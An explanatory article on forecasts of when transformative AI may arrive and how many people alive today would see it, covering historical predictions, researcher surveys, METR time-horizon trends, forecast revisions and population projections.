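# Living Through the AI Transition: Arguments, Forecasts and Historical Precedents

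## What does it mean to expect to live through an AI transition?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people need intelligence to do, such as translating a document, writing a program or planning an experiment. Some forecasters, philosophers and AI researchers expect it to change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. Many of them also expect a large share of people alive today to see this change. This expectation about timing has no agreed name and is not tied to any school of thought. People have reached it in different ways, one from coal statistics and another from a theory about machines that do research.

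Someone who expects to live through an AI transition has reason to reconsider a pension, a career or a government's plans for 2050. It helps to define that expectation first, because in ordinary talk people mean several things by it at once.

### Four separate claims

Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, an explanatory article of 2022, describes human-like machines as an invention that might plausibly arrive "in our, or our children's, lifetimes". That covers anything from next year to well into the next century. Someone who says that people today will live through an AI transition might mean any of the following:

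1. The transition begins while at least some people now alive are still living.
2. Most people now alive survive to its beginning.
3. It also finishes within their lifetimes.
4. The present is therefore an unusually influential time, in which people's choices count for more than at almost any other.

If the transition begins in 2090, a girl born in 2026 would be 64 and could well be alive to see it, so the first claim holds. Most of the eight billion people alive today would be dead, so the second fails. If the transition begins in 2045, most of them would still be alive. But if it then takes ninety years, it ends in 2135, when the girl would be 109, and the third claim fails. If it takes twenty years instead, she and most of her contemporaries would see all of it. Even then, the fourth claim doesn't follow, because they might have no special influence over the transition. It might go the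 same way whatever anybody did, or a later century might leave more to decide.

The fourth claim can also be true when the first is false. If people eventually settle the galaxy, but only in 100,000 years, everyone alive today is still part of a tiny, early fraction of everyone who will ever live, and might have an outsized effect on the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should believe this about their own time.

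### Which milestone?

To date the beginning of a transition a forecaster has to pick an event, and there are several on offer.

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, defines it more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and gives those two revolutions and the emergence of humans as examples. According to Our World in Data, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines it as software that raises the growth of gross world product to 20 or 30 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years; at 25 per cent, it doubles in about three. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was far below 20 per cent a year, so a person could confidently expect transformative AI in the first sense and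 think it very unlikely in Cotra's.

Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour when every occupation could be fully automated. Survey respondents expect the second much later, even though occupations seem to be made up of tasks, which suggests the two should arrive at about the same time. Our World in Data treats a third term, "human-level AI", as closely related to HLMI. It usually means AI that can do 90 or 99 per cent of the economically relevant tasks that people do, though a lower threshold counts only work that somebody could do remotely at a computer.

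HLMI and full automation are defined by what machines can do, while transformative AI is defined by how much the world has changed. A laboratory could build a system that meets the HLMI definition while hospitals, courts and building sites carry on much as before, perhaps for years. Machines that are very bad at some human tasks might also transform the economy by being extremely good at others. Two forecasters using different definitions can therefore give dates decades apart even if they agree about what will happen.

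The transition period, meaning the years between the first economy-wide effects of transformative AI and a new settled state, is even harder to date. Nobody can name the day on which effects become economy-wide, as researchers can for a test result, and historians will have to judge when the world has settled, if it settles at all. A forecast of HLMI in 2040 is at best a rough forecast of when the period might start. A fifty-year-old who hears it and concludes "I'll live through the transition" has no evidence about how long the transition will take.

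### From coal to automated research

The idea is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904), then in his sixties, used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the useful power obtained from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, since a ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end of that period. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he thought accurate enough.

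He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or maybe twenty-five, and remarked that the period mattered little until one admitted the acceleration. This passes over an important difference, because a steady doubling time and a shrinking one lead to very different futures. But he drew from it what may be the first forecast of this kind tied to a human lifetime. At the going rate, he wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000, including some who were already infants, would know how to control unlimited power.

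Adams conceded that if the human mind grew as a vegetable does, it must reach its limits. But by 1909, five years later, he had extended the law to thought itself, according to *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of this tradition by two political scientists at Georgetown University (Fisher and Severini, 2025). They report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

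The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or behaves irregularly, such as zero for 1/x. Its use for history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have said it only in conversation. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and his friend for 25 years, recorded the conversation in his 1958 memorial article, *John von Neumann*. As Fisher and Severini quote it, von Neumann said that ever-faster technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not go on. The remark included no date or explanation of how this would happen.

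In a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as more certain than the route to it. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he committed himself to a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

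Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the 1993 paper: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines set off an "intelligence explosion" by building better ones, and people race each other to get there because so much is at stake. The third was new, and it doesn't depend on any property of computers, only on enough people believing that the reward is real.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author, made the most ambitious attempt to turn all this into a law. He concedes that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. But he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and that each curve is steeper than the last, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and projects it forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence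 to merge.

Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has been his most persistent critic. Modis thinks the supposed exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off, but that is the question that matters to anyone who wants to know what will happen within a lifetime. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 per cent and still rising.

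Karnofsky's 2021 series of blog posts on the "most important century" relies less on curves. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose staff had written long technical reports on AI. He claims almost no originality for the series. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalled that he wrote it because he could point to all these reports but to no single place that set out the argument.

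His own summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, has five steps. First, the long-run future could be radically unfamiliar. He imagines "digital people", conscious beings who exist as software, can copy themselves, and might spread through the galaxy. Second, that future could come much sooner than most people think, because AI could cause an explosion in productivity. Third, AI capable of this looks more likely than not to arrive this century. Fourth, he argues that the present is a wild time on any view, given how recent and fast modern growth is, so the claims shouldn't be dismissed for sounding wild. Fifth, people alive today could affect the outcome for enormous numbers of others, but they aren't ready to.

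The second and third steps depend on an invention Karnofsky calls PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He defines it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many. He pictures some AIs that write papers or design experiments, others that learn to judge the results, and "manager" AIs that hand out the work. Today's computers help with research, but the limited number of people remains the bottleneck. PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas, and the cycle would repeat. How fast this could happen is a question for economists. The definition doesn't specify a speed, so research at twice the present pace and at a thousand times that pace would both qualify. Karnofsky lists the question of how complete the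 automation has to be as a weak point in his case.

*The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the Cold Takes series, is more careful about the fourth claim than its title suggests. It gives transformative AI a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. It then separates two meanings of "most important" and estimates how likely each is if something like PASTA arrives this century. The first is that this century is the best chance humans as they are now will ever have to shape what comes after them, which it considers at least 50 per cent likely. The second is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values get locked in for billions of years, and it gives this at least 25 per cent. If PASTA and transformative AI are roughly the same event, multiplying these figures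 by the two-in-three chance of arrival by 2100 gives at least one chance in three for the first meaning and one in six for the second. The estimates are rough, as the series acknowledges, but they allow up to a 50 per cent chance that this century is not the most important in either sense, even if the AI does arrive.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini divide the people in this debate into transformationalists, who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but dispute the rate or curve of change. Strong sceptics think that nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance,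 limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

"Strong" refers to confidence in one camp and to distrust of forecasting in the other, so a strong sceptic need not deny that the transition will come. The arrival of transformative AI in 2045 would not contradict Acemoglu's estimate, which covers only ten years. Vinge is also an awkward fit, because he doesn't treat the singularity as inevitable. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* presents it as the third of several scenarios, and in another, hardware and software settle into an equilibrium that lasts for thousands of years.

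According to Fisher and Severini, the camps divide over three questions that technical knowledge of AI can't settle:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could anyone recognise it? The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn gave reasons for doubt in the 1980s, and a person who thinks that only evolved brains can be intelligent has no use for forecasts of artificial intelligence.
- Over what span of time is it sensible to make predictions? Kurzweil starts from the Big Bang. Most academics won't touch anything of the kind.
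- What path does technology take? Here the two authors offer a simple model in which innovations compete with bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates; if the two keep pace, it stays steady; if innovations outrun bottlenecks, each one makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

They conclude that a transformationalist has to defend an answer to all three questions, and that the strongest version of the position is closer to faith than to science. This seems fair as a criticism of Kurzweil's talk of destiny. But they also say that the answers can't be proved scientifically, which goes too far for the third question. Economists can measure whether research is getting harder, and one team they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Forecasts with dates can also be checked, and Adams's has failed.

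Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the weak transformationalists. In 2009 he said that a "posthuman" future depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he took his dates from surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys merely passed on the singularity tradition in respectable form, since about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This is a good reason to distrust the sample, but it doesn't show that the respondents got their dates from Kurzweil.

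They do not discuss Karnofsky, but he would presumably belong with Bostrom, because he gives probabilities and calls his thesis far from certain. His argument avoids two of the three questions, though. It requires only machines that can do the research, not "genuine" intelligence or even artificial general intelligence, so Searle's doubts about whether a computer understands anything have little bearing on it. He also argues that growth can't simply continue, rather than assuming it will, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain today's rate for another 10,000 years. He says people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse instead.

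Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", fit Fisher and Severini's scheme less well. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy because people and institutions change slowly. This resembles weak scepticism, but they compare AI with technologies such as electricity. A change of that kind could well end up as large as the Industrial Revolution, which is enough to meet the definition of transformative AI. Of the four claims, they could accept that a transition begins within current lifetimes, and even that most people will live to see it start, but they doubt that it would be quick. The scheme has no separate place for that doubt, because it covers whether AI will transform society and leaves out how long the transformation takes.

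In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, thinks that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks, the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and the personal computer and the internet in its everyday use. Combining all three comparisons makes his view hard to disprove, but he also proposes tests that could distinguish a break with the past from more of the same. One test is how well society absorbs the change. AI fits the historical pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and breaks with it if events overwhelm them within months.

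## When do forecasters expect it, and how far can their dates be trusted?

Forecasters' central dates for very capable AI run from 2027 to 2098. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, so the list below gives the event with each year. Each year except the first is a median, meaning the forecaster sees an even chance of the event happening by then.

- 2027: an AI that can take over AI research. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, think this "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in that year if nobody deliberately slows the work down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes their November 2026 forecast in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.
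- 2032: the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it. The figure is from July 2026.
- 2034: AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.
- 2038: AI capable of taking over the world, with science and technology moving at least twice as fast as before. This is what the philosopher Toby Ord means by transformative AI, as he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026.
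- 2042: HLMI, in the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers.
- 2047 and 2050: artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The earlier one is the median of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the later one is the median of AI experts.
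- 2098: full automation of labour, in the same AI Impacts survey that gave 2042.

These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Alexander gives his version of AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. Ord thinks transformative AI within nine months is unlikely, but he can't rule it out. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80 per cent chance. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 per cent, half of 80, than to 50.

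Some researchers think AGI already exists. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 22 per cent said AGI exists today, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Yet 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but if a fifth of respondents think AGI is already here, the term is probably too loosely defined for forecasting dates.

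### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, so the answers predate almost two years of new systems. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

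The even-odds date for HLMI was 2061 in the first round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Over eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, with the biggest drop between 2022 and 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked for forecasts in two ways (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years HLMI would take to reach each. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely HLMI was by each. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the twofold difference came from the wording.

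The published date blends the two. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three answers and then average all the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Someone might give full automation a 5 per cent chance in ten years, 10 per cent in twenty and 30 per cent in fifty, without ever saying when the chance reaches 50 per cent. That year comes from the analyst's curve and lies well beyond the last year on the form. A date such as 2098, more than seventy years after the respondents answered, probably depends heavily on curves like this.

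In 2023, Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when researchers were asked directly about HLMI and 93 years when they were asked directly about full automation.

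### Why are two similar questions 56 years apart?

That last difference has appeared in every survey. It was more than 60 years in the first three and is 56 years in the latest.

Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet the respondents put it half a century later.

Both survey questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore any part of the work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The decades employers may take to adopt what machines can do therefore should not explain the gap between the two estimates, although some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, nevertheless says that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

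Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. The second difference seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures the average task. The two groups of respondents also differed, with 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation, so the gap needn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

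A respondent who was 30 in December 2024 would be 48 in 2042 and 104 in 2098, so whether researchers seem to expect machines to outdo people at everything "within our lifetimes" depends on which date is quoted. AI Impacts has usually led with the earlier one. In announcing the 2022 results, Grace (2022) conceded that the headline figure was biased because it left out the answers on full automation.

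The 2098 date is weaker evidence against a transition within current lifetimes than it seems, though, because a transformation could come before the last occupation is automated. It could still come well after HLMI. The 2023 respondents' median answer was a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. If HLMI arrives in 2042, those thirty years end in 2072.

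### From brains to task horizons

Surveys collect opinions, and many forecasters would rather project something they can measure. The best-known attempt is a long draft report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2020. It tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive from the computing power needed to train it, using the brain as a reference point.

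She began with several guesses at the amount needed. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then thirty years of life, or about a billion seconds, comes to 10^24 operations. That was her low anchor. The high one was all the computation that nervous systems had performed over the course of evolution, at about 10^41. Other anchors in between started from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. She then projected how large a training run somebody could afford in each future year:

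affordable computation = money spent × operations per dollar × gains from better algorithms

Transformative AI becomes likely once this figure exceeds the requirement. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and estimated an even chance by about 2050. Karnofsky drew on her report for his 2021 estimate of an even chance by 2060. In 2022 Cotra moved her own date to about 2040.

Cotra's highest anchor is 10^17 times her lowest, so the result depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted, and nobody could test whether brains were a good guide. Forecasters have since moved to measuring the models themselves, including Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and produces the measurements most forecasters use.

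METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

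If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it will grow to L in d × log₂(L/H) months. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The table shows when the horizon would reach one working month at each rate, starting from Opus 4.6.

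| Required success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12 hours | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| 80 per cent | 70 minutes | spring 2030 | spring 2028 |

The same post argues that the faster rate is unlikely to last. It attributes the speedup to companies putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That spending could grow very quickly from a small base, but its growth has to slow once it makes up a sizeable part of the budget. The post forecasts this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but its median estimate is still three years to AGI.

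The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to predict the same measure. In April 2026 the best 80 per cent horizon was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the old rate. Tenfold growth would give more than seven hours. The experts expected eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent success only by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Even at the old rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the median expert's 2030 date implies a slowdown.

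### Where the extrapolation breaks

The most immediate problem is that METR is running out of tasks. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. When a model solves nearly every task, there is no task length at which its success rate falls to half. Harder tasks are expensive because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. The forecasts in the table above therefore cover a range of horizons for which nobody has good measurements.

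The dates also depend on how reliable the AI must be. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent, and requiring 80 per cent delays the dates in the table by one or two years. Failing one task in five would still be unacceptable in most jobs. Nobody can say how much longer 99 per cent would take, since measuring it would require far more tasks and almost no marking errors.

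Going from METR's results to predictions about jobs is a further step, because its tasks are mostly software, with clear instructions and a definite end. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work. They used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 per cent by autumn 2025. If this trend continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most such tasks by 2030.

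This is further from automating office work than it may seem, because the standard is only "minimally sufficient quality" and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt. Small error rates also add up. If a project consists of twenty tasks and any failure spoils it, a model that succeeds at 97 per cent of tasks completes the project 54 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 88 per cent completes it 8 per cent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic where a model can check its own work or a colleague catches the mistake, and it ignores the parts of a job that aren't text. Ord adds that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to gain the experience that a senior post requires.

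Doubts like these may explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks in 2030 but don't expect AGI until 2050. The AI Futures Project expects the steps to follow each other quickly, because developers would use an AI that can do AI research to work on whatever the next AI still lacks.

### The forecast that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so readers can follow how its dates have changed. When the group released *AI 2027* in spring 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had just moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. His colleagues' medians ran into the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, though the title does little to convey this.

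In December 2025 the group replaced its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also explains that the original model used METR's horizons to set the amount of computing power needed for an Automated Coder, much as Cotra's report used brains to set its computing requirement.

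The largest recent change came in November 2026, when Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Its members say the biggest reason for the change was a report published that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

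METR's staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their main evidence was a benchmark index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

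This would be a big change if it holds. Shortly before, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had described a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that as much progress as in the six years to 2024 would soon be made in two. That would be three times the old speed, the top of the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it. The bottom of the range, 1.3 times, would give only 2.6 years of progress in two years.

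One report may not justify a three-year revision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known website, notes the report's caveats. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

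Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also thinks that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who follow the field full-time underestimated a change already under way, and they could overestimate the pace next year.

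### Do forecasters put it inside their own lifetimes?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to an old suspicion that people predict wonderful technology will arrive just before they expect to die. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected the technology to arrive in time to save them, and the journalist Joel Garreau had observed something similar. If the law holds for AI, a forecast of 2045 is better evidence of the forecaster's age than of when the technology will arrive.

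Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. For each forecaster whose age they could establish, they compared the predicted date with the year in which that person could expect to die. If the law held, the predicted dates would cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, but they found no such clustering.

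They did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Experts and amateurs gave much the same dates, and predictions that had already failed looked like those still open. AI Impacts later examined age directly in the same collection. Older forecasters have fewer years left, so under the law they should expect AI sooner. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait, and concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

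This rules out the strong version, in which people fit the date to their own deaths, but it doesn't fully answer the suspicion. A forty-year-old who always says "twenty years" will name a date within their own lifetime, whether out of hope or because twenty years is soon enough to interest people but far enough off to avoid embarrassment. The collection is also small and isn't a random sample, so it could easily miss a weak effect.

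The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough check on the twenty-year habit. If researchers simply predicted the same wait each time, their date would move one year later every year. Instead, it has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. But the wait is now 18 years, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. If a survey in 2034 gives 2052, again 18 years away, the habit will look like the better explanation.

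Past predictions about AI give some reason to doubt forecasters' dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record".

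Polls have at least been less wild than individual predictions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, defined HLMI more loosely, as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. The current forecast for a much more demanding milestone is 2042. This may mean the experts surveyed in 2012–13 were too cautious, but it can't show that they were right, because the date they gave hasn't come yet.

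Short-term predictions are easier to check, and they have been wrong in both directions. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues carried over from the earlier survey. The 2016 group had apparently been too optimistic about tasks such as folding laundry or playing a new video game. The acceleration that METR reported in 2026 was a surprise in the other direction, since Kokotajlo had given something like it about a 4 per cent chance.

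### Who makes the forecasts, and who profits?

People who believe that machines can think are more likely to become AI researchers, and the researchers who expect results soon are more likely to write about dates. Journalists then prefer to report a specific, near date such as 2027 over a vague forecast of "probably not for decades". As a result, the forecasts that reach the public give earlier dates than the average of informed opinion. A survey that picks its respondents by publication record avoids the last two biases, but its respondents are still more likely than other people to believe that machines can think.

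The AI Impacts survey has its own biases, some of which push the date later. The sample probably contains too few staff from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and tend to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The survey's respondents would also give an earlier date today if they have reacted to the last two years as other forecasters have. The low response rate could bias the result either way. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but they couldn't tell whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

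Commercial interest mostly favours early dates. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres needs investors to believe the returns are close, and it chooses which of its internal figures to release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects several of these. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code it merged in November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of human labour. Neither figure measures how much sooner the research gets done. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR's benchmark measure put the company's progress at about twice its old rate. Both could be true if the work AI speeds up isn't what limits research, but a forecaster who relied on the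 employees' impressions would get much earlier dates.

Forecasters can have incentives to give late dates as well as early ones. A company that fears regulation has reason to say dangerous AI is far off, and a sceptic with a reputation to protect has reason to overlook faster progress. Groups that warn about AI attract more money and attention when the danger seems close, which favours early dates. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. That would be surprising if early dates were only a sales pitch, although a leading company might benefit if everyone slowed down.

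The forecasters also rely on the same evidence, METR's time horizons. Alexander cites them as a reason for his dates, the AI Futures Project built its original model on them, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panels to predict them. A flaw in METR's tasks would affect all three, so their agreement that AI is improving quickly is weaker evidence than it would be if each had measured progress separately.

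## How many people alive today would see it?

Half of the people alive today will have died by about 2075, so most will live to see the transition begin only if it starts before then. That date comes from population projections, which are much more reliable than AI forecasts because the people in question have already been born.

### The surviving share

The surviving share, L(t), is the fraction of the people alive in 2026 who will still be alive in year t:

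L(t) = people aged t − 2026 or over in year t ÷ world population in 2026

The people alive in mid-2026 who survive to mid-2050 will then be aged 24 or over, so they can be counted using the United Nations' population projections. The latest edition is from 2024 and the next is due in July 2027, according to Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, which puts the world's population at 8.30 billion in July 2026. The UN doesn't publish the share who survive, so the shares below, and the other results in this section that rest on them, are original calculations.

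The number of people alive today who will still be alive in 2050 is the projected population that year minus everyone born between now and then. The Population Institute (2025) gives the UN's projected total as 9.6 billion, and Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, puts 3.25 billion of those people under 25. About 3.1 billion will be under 24 and so are not yet born, which leaves 6.5 billion survivors, or 78 per cent of today's 8.30 billion.

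| Year | Age of survivors | Survivors (billions) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 and over | 8.1 | 97% |
| 2040 | 14 and over | 7.4 | 89% |
| 2050 | 24 and over | 6.5 | 78% |
| 2060 | 34 and over | 5.7 | 68% |
| 2075 | 49 and over | 4.1 | 50% |
| 2100 | 74 and over | 1.5 | 18% |

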